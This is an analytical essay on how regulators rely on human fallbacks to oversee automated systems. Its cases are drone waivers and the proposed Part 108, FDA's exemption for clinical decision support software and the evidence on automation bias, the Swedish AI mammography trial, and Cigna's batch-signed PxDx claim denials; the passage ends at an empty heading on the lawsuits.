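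Each model went through a programme assessment, product tests, an evaluation of how the company would implement the scheme and a final review, according to China Services Info's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets*. The permit is much narrower than a UN approval because it covers only a named model on particular roads. Officials can easily check a car's speed, lane and location, and low speeds make a bad handover less dangerous.

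Changan's evidence is mostly about how the car drives. In Just Auto's *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China*, Changan says it tested 185 categories of driving scenario and encountered a complex risk about every 39 kilometres. Those figures don't show how many drivers were ready when the car signalled them to take over, or how well they drove in the next 40 seconds.

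## Drone waivers and the people who must watch the sky

A drone has no one on board, so American rules put its human fallback on the ground, watching the sky. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies fly drones of less than 55 pounds under Part 107, a set of rules that require the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. Most waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight rely on electronic signals to detect other aircraft. A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would make these flights routine.

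### What Part 107 asks of the people

Under Part 107, the pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars or a camera feed. Someone must track the drone's position and direction, watch for other aircraft, and make sure it endangers nobody. The drone must give way to all other aircraft.

The pilot can share this work with a visual observer and then look down at the controls, but the drone must stay close enough for both of them to see. They must stay in contact throughout the flight. Nobody may pilot or observe more than one drone at a time.

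Eyesight limits how far these flights can go. A person with normal vision can make out detail down to about a sixtieth of a degree, which is how large a 35-centimetre drone appears at about 1.2 kilometres. The drone has to be much closer before anyone can tell which way it is pointing.

The rules are much less demanding about qualifications. The pilot has to pass a written test, but an observer needs no certificate, and neither has to take an eye test. Neither may work drunk or with a medical condition they know would interfere with the job. The FAA can test or inspect an observer, but it would have to send someone to the field where the observer is standing.

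### How well people see an approaching aircraft

Some of the best evidence on spotting aircraft comes from pilots in the air. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (1991), by J. W. Andrews of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes a test in which 24 pilots flew cross-country and called out any traffic they saw, among other tasks. They believed the study was about workload. A second aircraft repeatedly approached on a near-collision course, and the pilots spotted it in 36 of 64 encounters, at a median distance of about one nautical mile.

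FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to avoid a collision after an aircraft comes into view. Recognising the aircraft takes about a second, realising that it is on a collision course takes five, and deciding what to do takes four. The last two seconds are the delay before the pilot's own aircraft responds. The human part therefore takes 10.5 seconds, and a drone still needs time after that to get out of the way.

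The table applies this estimate to an aircraft approaching at 100 knots and a drone that descends at 5 metres per second.

| What has to happen | Time needed | Distance the aircraft covers |
|---|---|---|
| The crew sees the aircraft, recognises the danger and reacts | 10.5 seconds | 540 metres |
| The drone also descends 30 metres | 16.5 seconds | 850 metres |
| The drone also descends 120 metres, from its usual maximum height to the ground | 34.5 seconds | 1,775 metres |

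A nautical mile is 1,852 metres, so spotting an aircraft at the median distance would leave just enough time even for the full descent. An observer who has to alert a separate pilot would use up some of that time. The 28 encounters in which the pilots saw nothing are a bigger problem.

Those results do not give a detection rate for observers on the ground. An observer has nothing else to do, can often hear an engine, and can face the direction from which traffic is likely to come. But trees hide low aircraft, and observers on the ground have difficulty judging whether two distant aircraft will collide. An observer may also watch an empty sky for hours, a task much like the one in Mackworth's vigilance experiments.

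A regulator could measure how well a drone crew's observer spots air traffic by sending a light aircraft past the crew, at a safe distance and without warning, and recording when the observer calls it out. Part 107 requires no such test, so an operator can comply without knowing whether its observers would spot half of approaching aircraft or nearly all of them.

Related flight tests by Lincoln Laboratory found that when a traffic alert told people where to look, one second of searching was about as effective as eight seconds without an alert. This suggests that an observer with a receiver that detects nearby aircraft would be a better fallback than either alone.

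### How a waiver works

A waiver applicant describes the flight and explains why it would be safe. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the explanation must cover how the crew will know the drone's position, avoid other aircraft and detect malfunctions, and how the company will train the crew. The FAA can grant the waiver if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's terms. A waiver usually lasts up to four years and names a person responsible for following its conditions.

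The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, reviewed the waiver process between May 2017 and September 2018. Its report, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that the FAA's Flight Standards office had turned down 73% of requests for operational waivers, such as those for flying over people or out of sight. The FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* describes many applications as two sentences or shorter, which is too little to assess the risk. The refusal rate is therefore evidence that the FAA insisted on a written case, but much weaker evidence of how well it judged good applications.

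The FAA's usual waiver for night flights required at least one visual observer and documented training for both pilot and observer in the visual illusions that darkness causes. In 2021 the FAA replaced these waivers with a general rule. The drone must carry an anti-collision light visible for at least three statute miles, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The pilot still needs training, but the rule no longer requires an observer.

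In January 2021, American Robotics, which makes inspection drones, got one of the best-known approvals for flight beyond the pilot's sight. It could fly automated drones in rural areas, below 400 feet, without a pilot or observer on site. The company still had to assign each flight a person who ran the safety checks remotely and was responsible for the flight. It used acoustic sensors to detect approaching aircraft, but the remote person could not watch the sky for any the sensors missed.

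A Part 107 waiver cannot allow a drone to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. Delivery companies instead use Part 135, the rules for small airlines, and usually need exemptions from the parts written for aircraft with people aboard. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven certificated drone operators under Part 135. In 2023 the FAA let one of them, UPS Flight Forward, control flights from a remote operations centre without observers along the route.

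### What the sensors can miss

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Most relied on ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, altitude and speed at least once a second, and a drone operator with ADS-B In receives the signal.

At one company that GAO's auditors met, staff in an operations centre monitor nearby aircraft on a screen and direct the drones to avoid them. Some drones have software that can move them out of the way automatically, but the operator has to move the others. This job is easier than that of an observer scanning the sky, because the screen shows each aircraft's position and height.

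The FAA does not require every aircraft to broadcast its position. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without ADS-B Out, the equipment that sends this signal, in parts of the airspace, often at the low altitudes that drones use. Some military and law enforcement flights can also turn it off. Even an attentive operator watching a screen would get no warning of these aircraft, and better training or more staff at the screen would not help.

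General aviation groups told GAO that the safest approach today would be to combine ADS-B with a camera, acoustic sensor or ground radar. One avionics manufacturer said cameras can be more effective than a visual observer at finding hard-to-see aircraft. That may be right, although the claim comes from the industry that makes such equipment. Extra sensors also add weight, which can affect safety. The FAA has approved each of these technologies for at least one operator, but most waivers use ADS-B In.

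### Few inspections after approval

Before Part 107 took effect in 2016, companies flew drones under individual exemptions. DOT OIG's *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016) found that the FAA did not verify whether exemption holders met their conditions, and that some were breaking them. The FAA's field offices, which are responsible for inspections, often did not know where or when drones would be flying in their areas. The auditors called the FAA's oversight "reactive" and recommended periodic inspections of commercial operators.

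The 2018 audit similarly found that the FAA had inspected few drone operators for compliance with the regulations and the terms of their waivers. Inspectors also had limited access to data about operators, earlier inspections and risks. As a result, the FAA had no assurance that operators were complying.

If field offices do not know when drone flights will take place, they cannot plan visits to check on visual observers. This is a serious gap because an inspector can read a training record at any time, but must visit during a flight to see whether an observer is present and watching the sky.

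DOT OIG made eight recommendations, and three of them bear most directly on what happens after the FAA grants a waiver:

- Field offices should inspect a sample of commercial operators in their areas for two years.
- The FAA should use inspection and risk data to build a risk profile of small commercial operators, and update it periodically.
- The FAA should tell field offices how to find information about operators who hold waivers.

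The FAA objected to the auditors' recommendation of two years of sample inspections. It offered instead to add new drone oversight items to its national inspection programme for 2019, and the auditors accepted that this met the intent of the recommendation, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018).

All eight recommendations were closed between February 2019 and March 2020, according to DOT OIG's *Recommendation Dashboard*. The one on sample inspections closed on 28 August 2019, the same day as the 2016 recommendation to begin periodic inspections. The one on the risk profile had closed four months earlier, so the profile's first version could not have drawn on a completed round of the new inspections.

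Auditors close a recommendation when they are satisfied with the agency's response, so a closure doesn't show that inspectors later visited many waiver holders. The FAA never agreed to the two-year sample that would have shown how often crews followed their waiver conditions.

A later internal FAA audit concluded that the agency had not consistently applied its own process for managing safety risks when deciding on waivers and exemptions. The FAA adopted a policy to correct this in October 2019, according to GAO. In a separate review, GAO told the FAA to identify what data it needed to evaluate its oversight of small drones. Nine of the 11 law enforcement bodies GAO asked about drone incidents said that officers may not know how to respond or what to report to the FAA. Police officers are among the few outsiders likely to meet a drone crew at work, so they could help by reporting missing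 observers.

The FAA does not appear to have publicly penalised a waiver holder because an observer was missing or inattentive. The closest case is probably that of Sky Elements, which had a waiver for drone shows in which one pilot controls hundreds of drones. In December 2024, several of its drones fell during a show in Orlando, Florida, and seriously injured a boy. The FAA suspended the waiver, but the early findings of the accident investigation concerned errors in setting up the drones' flight paths. The case also came to the FAA's attention because of an injury in front of a crowd, whereas an observer who looks at a phone during an uneventful flight would leave no such evidence.

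### Part 108 and the end of the pilot

The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 so that companies could fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had not appeared as of 3 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the rule since 10 July, and the legal deadline for publication was 7 December. The details below therefore come from the proposal and may change.

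Part 108 would replace the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all the company's flights. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones in the air, possibly several at once, and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

The coordinator would have little or no manual control. The drone would fly its route automatically, and the coordinator could give it simple commands, such as to land or return. This puts the coordinator somewhere between a remote assistant and a remote driver. The proposal sets no fixed ratio of drones to coordinators, so the staffing problem of driverless taxis could arise here too, for example if a sudden storm made every drone in an area need attention at once.

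Critics object that this removes the human fallback. A trained pilot who can take the controls may be able to save a drone in a situation the software's designers did not foresee. A coordinator with only a few commands has fewer options, and one who oversees twenty drones may not notice the problem. If coordinators did not need a pilot's certificate, the FAA would also lose one of its simplest checks, the power to test and suspend them individually.

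The FAA favors automation because it thinks manual control would add little to these flights and could introduce errors. The drone is out of sight, so the human has no better view than its sensors. The connection can fail, so the drone must be able to fly and land safely without instructions. The FAA also wants the company, rather than an individual pilot, to be responsible for the operation, since the company chooses the drone, the software and the number of staff.

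The FAA has the stronger argument about avoiding collisions. It estimates that a human takes more than ten seconds to see, judge and react, and a coordinator would first have to notice which of several drones was in danger. Software can begin to turn a drone away much sooner. The objection is stronger for unusual problems that develop over minutes, such as smoke or a helicopter landing near a road accident. A human can use information that the drone lacks in these cases, if the company employs enough coordinators and gives them the authority to stop flights.

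In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects large benefits for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but argues that success depends on getting the safety architecture right. That architecture includes right-of-way rules.

### Moving the fallback into the other aircraft

Today a drone flying under Part 107 must yield to all other aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. Ryan explains that the exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, aircraft in the busier classes of controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

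This would give drones a clear rule for the aircraft they are least able to detect. But it would also make the pilot of a glider or crop duster the human fallback for an automated drone. That pilot may never have heard of the drone and would have to see it to comply.

Pilots are bad at spotting small drones. In *Cleared to Land* (2019), Ryan Wallace and colleagues had pilots approach a runway with a small drone nearby. The pilots spotted it in 12 of 40 encounters, and when it was hovering, in only 3 of 22. Moving drones were easier to see in the experiment, and larger delivery drones should be easier too. Even so, a right-of-way rule that relies on a human seeing a small drone in time requires something people often cannot do.

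The rule might still improve safety if it persuades more pilots to carry a device that broadcasts their position. The FAA seems to recognise that this part of the proposal is difficult, since it reopened public comments in January 2026 specifically on these devices and on right of way. A month later, GAO criticised the agency for not setting specific milestones or clearly dividing roles for developing two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. The Department of Transportation agreed to GAO's recommendation to define both.

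### Europe's risk assessment

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many flights that go beyond their standard rules. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground and the chance of meeting another aircraft. If the combined risk is higher, the operator needs more safeguards and must provide stronger evidence for them. A declaration is enough for low assurance. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high assurance also requires a competent third party to validate that evidence.

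SORA is also more specific than Part 107 about detecting other aircraft. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, the operator should detect about half of nearby aircraft where the risk of an encounter is low, and about 90% where it is moderate. An inspector can compare these figures with test results. But if the pilot or an observer keeps the drone in view, that is sufficient under SORA, and the operator should have a written plan for spotting and avoiding traffic but doesn't have to meet a detection rate. A company that replaces its observers with sensors may therefore have to prove what share of aircraft the sensors detect, which it never had to do for the observers.

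## Decision support software that a doctor must be able to review

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In the United States it would ordinarily count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition on condition that a clinician can review the basis for each recommendation, in effect accepting the clinician's judgement in place of the regulator's. Developers of exempt software do not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, according to a law firm's summary, Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

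### Four criteria

The agency explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
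3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

The rule about images and signals excludes much of medical AI. A program may use a radiologist's written report, but it is a device if it analyses the X-ray itself. It may use a single blood glucose result, but not the stream of readings from a continuous monitor.

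One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, test results and demographics from the patient's record and compares them with practice guidelines. It shows the doctor how the patient matches the criteria for each treatment and points out any missing data. The decision isn't urgent, and the FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to understand the guidelines.

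A sepsis alarm does not qualify for the exemption. It may use the same kind of medical record as software that does, but it tells staff that a particular patient may have a life-threatening condition, which the FDA treats as a specific diagnostic output rather than a recommendation to consider. It also fails the requirement for independent review, because someone responding to an emergency is unlikely to have time to study the basis for the alarm. The FDA therefore keeps the power to examine the software itself, which is sensible because a human reviewer is a poor safeguard when there is no time to review.

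### What changed in January 2026

The FDA took a stricter view in its September 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the agency had added conditions not in the law. The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new version on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions.

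| Issue | FDA (2022) | FDA in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the criteria on recommendations and on review | Count against the software under the criterion on review |
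| Explanation | Inputs, logic or methods, data and validation | Inputs, data and validation, with a summary of the general approach at a level that suits the user |
| Automation bias | Discussed under recommendations, as a reason for caution about single outputs and urgent decisions | Discussed under review, with no warning about single outputs |

The change on single recommendations matters most. Under the 2022 guidance, even a risk score for a disease counted as a specific output and made the software a device. The FDA will now not enforce its device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, or one that recommends a particular antibiotic. This applies only if a clinician considers the output and the software meets the other criteria. These programs are still legally devices, so the agency could reverse this policy without a new law.

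A good argument for the change is that when only one treatment is suitable, adding two poor alternatives to the screen does not improve the doctor's review. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and doctors often disagree about that. In the antibiotic example, several drugs might be reasonable.

The change on time-critical decisions is smaller than it looks. Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras, two FDA officials, confirmed at a public meeting in March that urgency still counts under independent review. In their slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can escape enforcement, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. The guidance sets no cutoff in hours or days, so a developer whose software predicts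 events a week ahead has to guess how the FDA will treat it.

The FDA now recommends that explanations put the most useful information first and avoid information overload. Few doctors will read a long account of an algorithm between appointments, so a shorter explanation may lead to more review, though it may also give doctors less to review. Knowing that a program uses "statistical modeling", for example, does not help a doctor decide whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The FDA still recommends showing relevant details about the patient, and it notes that seeing how the software applied its logic to those details helps.

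In 2022 the FDA warned that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It dropped that warning in 2026, when it also became more permissive about software that gives a single answer. In the new guidance, it still warns that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry, and cites a 2004 conference paper. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revision as incremental. That is fair for the four criteria, which Congress wrote and the FDA cannot change, but less fair for products that give one answer.

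### A test of what the developer intends

Under the law, the exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to enable an independent review, even if clinicians never carry one out. If a doctor accepts every suggestion from the kidney software and never opens a guideline, the software can stay exempt, because the explanation is available and the developer did not intend anyone to skip it.

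In another of the FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The use isn't urgent, and the doctor should have time to assess the evidence. The program is still a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that drove the recommendation. The developer could apparently make the same algorithm exempt by disclosing that information, even if no doctor ever read it.

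An official could check a product's labels, screens and advertising against the criteria in an afternoon. But developers do not submit exempt software to the FDA, so the official would have to come across it first. The exemption does not require anyone to record how often clinicians open the explanation, how long they spend on it, or how often they reject a wrong recommendation. There is also no signature like the one a doctor puts on an insurance denial.

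The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the review criterion. Such a test could be very informative if it included some wrong recommendations and counted how many the clinicians caught. The FDA does not specify this test design or ask to see the results.

### Complaints, inspections and warning letters

Anyone can report a problem with exempt software to the FDA, but nobody has to. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), which Congress requires every two years, found more benefits than risks but warned that harmful events may therefore be underrepresented. The problems reported to the agency included two errors in checking medication orders. In one, the software sent the wrong identifier for a drug. In the other, it gave no warning when a nurse or doctor scanned a drug that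 did not match the order. Neither error harmed a patient.

Reports like these depend on someone noticing a malfunction. If software recommends a plausible but inferior treatment and the doctor agrees, there is no malfunction to notice, and the patient's decline may look like the ordinary course of the disease.

After notice and a public comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can end the exemption for a software function that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. Most of the evidence for such an order would have to come from voluntary reports.

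The FDA can also conclude that a product never qualified. In 2023 it sent a warning letter to Abiomed, a device manufacturer. According to *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, the agency found that Abiomed's product was a medical device that lacked premarket approval. Citeline's *Abiomed Letter Underscores Questions On FDA's Clinical Decision Support Guidance* linked the letter to the industry's complaint that the 2022 guidance went beyond the FDA's authority. McCarty (2023), in *Abiomed warning letter for final deviation seen as opening salvo*, wrote that the letter may have seemed an enforcement outlier.

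Officials can find evidence against a company in the advertising on its website, without visiting the company. AGG's *AI Claims* describes a letter to another company whose marketing implied that its software could assess the risk of falls or cognitive decline, which went beyond the use the FDA had cleared.

Such letters are rare. *Nihon Kohden Digital Health warning letter*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that 83 of 3,612 FDA warning letters involved a device that is or contains software. Both letters above went to companies the FDA already had reason to know, because one made devices and the other had a cleared product. A start-up that sells only exempt software has no such relationship with the agency. In both cases the FDA judged the product and the company's claims about it, which would not show whether doctors were checking the software's output.

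### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the test that the FDA does not ask for. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

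| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since it may be only one step off, and a system that was wrong this often would be unlikely to last in a clinic. Still, the experiment raises doubts about the idea behind the exemption. The basis for the recommendation was the mammogram itself, which every radiologist had on the screen and knew how to read, so they could all review it independently, but many still went along with the suggestion.

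Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested the obvious remedy, better explanations, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

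Some clinicians also saw a heat map showing which regions of the chest X-ray had driven the prediction. For the biased model, the map highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which could have alerted a careful reader that something was wrong. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This was about two points better than with the biased model and no explanation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

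These figures suggest that such a tool does more harm than good when it gives biased advice in more than about 20% of cases. If a share *p* of cases gets the biased advice and the rest get the standard model's, the losses equal the gains when 11.3 × *p* = 2.9 × (1 − *p*). A tool that misleads doctors in one case in fifty would still help them on average, but the patients in those cases would be worse off than if their doctors had never seen its advice.

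The FDA recommends written explanations of the software's sources, data and validation. These might work better than heat maps because a doctor can compare them with what they know about the patient, or worse because they take longer to read. Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, so there is little reason to assume that written ones work.

Software that reads mammograms or chest X-rays is a device in any case. Programs that work from written notes come closer to qualifying for the exemption, and researchers have begun to test language models in that role. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its output critically. Each doctor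 worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice that was free of errors, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases contained planted errors, so if the whole gap came from those cases, it was about 28 points there. The doctors did not have to use the advice, and they had more training than most doctors who use such tools. The trial was small and used written cases, but its result fits the other two experiments.

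Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomised 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 with their usual reference material or the usual material alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Current models are far stronger than either model in these trials, so they should mislead doctors less often. But wrongly overruling them does more harm, and doctors are more tempted to stop checking them.

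How doctors and software work together seems to make some difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians use a system in which clinician and AI each made a separate assessment, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that forming a judgment first helps when the advice is misleading. An average score across mostly good advice could easily hide that benefit.

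### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised trial in the field suggests that AI can help radiologists, although the evidence so far might seem to show otherwise. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, followed about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, software first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. These radiologists could also see the software's findings.

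Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. These "interval cancers" matter most for judging what a radiologist missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The improvement came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 338, compared with 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, only 11 fewer than the other group's 93. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would not have caused symptoms before the next one. Finding them early may still save lives, though some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

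Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. The AI arrangement removed the second reader from most mammograms and did at least as well on interval cancers, which is evidence against the assumption that more human review is always safer. A regulator that insisted on two human readers for every image would have prevented this arrangement.

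The Swedish trial's results are compatible with those of the experiments with planted errors. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial measured overall results with a system that is usually right. Skitka's students likewise did better overall with a computer aid, even though they missed more when it failed. The trial does not show how often a radiologist spotted a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. It also tested only one AI system in one country, with radiologists who read mammograms all the time.

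### Organised reading and warnings on a screen

A screening radiologist's job is to look at mammograms. Time is set aside for this, every image needs a recorded decision, and the AI helps determine how many people look at each image. The programme can also find many of its mistakes later by matching interval cancers to the earlier images.

Clinicians usually see an on-screen warning while they are busy with something else. It appears among other warnings, and they can dismiss it with one click. If most warnings are false, ignoring them becomes a reasonable habit. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) evaluates a widely used sepsis alarm using data from about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model would have flagged 18% of the stays while missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged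 patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The studies that the FDA collected for Congress contain similar signs. Doctors who helped design a prediabetes reminder felt inundated with notifications and regularly bypassed or postponed them so they could see patients. The monthly share of physical activity reminders that clinicians opened and signed ranged from 2% to 65%. Clinicians often used a tool for treating gonorrhoea and preventing HIV, but reported that it did not change what they did.

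Some warnings nevertheless work well. In 11 hospitals, a notice that appeared when a doctor ordered an unnecessary test for a bowel infection cut orders by 27.3%. The notice dealt with a single decision and gave a fact the doctor could check immediately, such as that the patient had been given a laxative in the past 48 hours. The hospitals could also count orders before and after introducing it. The counts show that the notice changed what doctors did, but not whether they would have noticed if it had been wrong.

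## Doctors who must sign an insurer's denial

When an American health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds, a doctor usually has to sign the refusal. Many states let insurers use software to sort and approve claims but require a qualified clinician to make medical denials. In California, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care "for reasons of medical necessity". Unlike the exemption for decision support software, this condition puts a doctor's name on every denial.

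The signing requirement also puts the doctor in an awkward position, because a denial reduces what the health plan pays and each minute the doctor spends reviewing it costs the insurer money.

### One claim, from flag to signature

In autumn 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his company's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, followed his claim in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum.

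Cigna had handled the claim through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works roughly like this:

1. After treating the patient, the provider sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the codes with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for that procedure. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
3. If they do not match, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna.
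4. The medical director signs the denial, and the patient gets a letter with that doctor's name on it.
5. The patient can appeal, or the provider can resubmit the bill with a different diagnosis code.

Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

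Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This reason was strange because the test was what found the deficiency. He then went to an outside reviewer, who decided about seven months after the test that it had been justified, and Cigna paid.

### 300,000 denials in two months

According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial had rejected 121,000 claims in January and February.

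Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials is damaging even without it. Two months contain about 320 working hours, so a doctor who did nothing else could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each of 121,000 claims. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. This assumes that the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

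Cost helps explain why doctors signed the denials so quickly. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of a conventional review, so the savings depended on doctors spending almost no time on each claim.

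### Cigna's defence

Cigna describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. In-network providers should not bill patients for denied claims. The company also says it has no financial incentive to deny claims, because the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it manages.

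When the codes do not match, a physician reviews the claim individually, and Cigna sends no more than 50 claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, Cigna adds that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

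Some of this is persuasive. A delayed payment for a vitamin D test is much less serious than a refusal to allow surgery, and a provider can often fix a wrong code in minutes. But the 94% figure isn't evidence about the doctors, because software pays those claims without them, and the human fallback matters only for the other 6%.

Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, which rejects some bills without asking a doctor when the diagnosis code is unsuitable. If PxDx only checked codes, a doctor would have little to do. But Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer to a lawsuit that it has used PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary. California's rule does not allow a computer to deny care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary.

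Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it to ProPublica by saying that the list identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". If the list is nearly always right, a doctor who agrees with it in one second will nearly always be right too. But then the signature only satisfies the law, and patients whose circumstances the list does not cover have no protection until they appeal.

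### The lawsuits over PxDx

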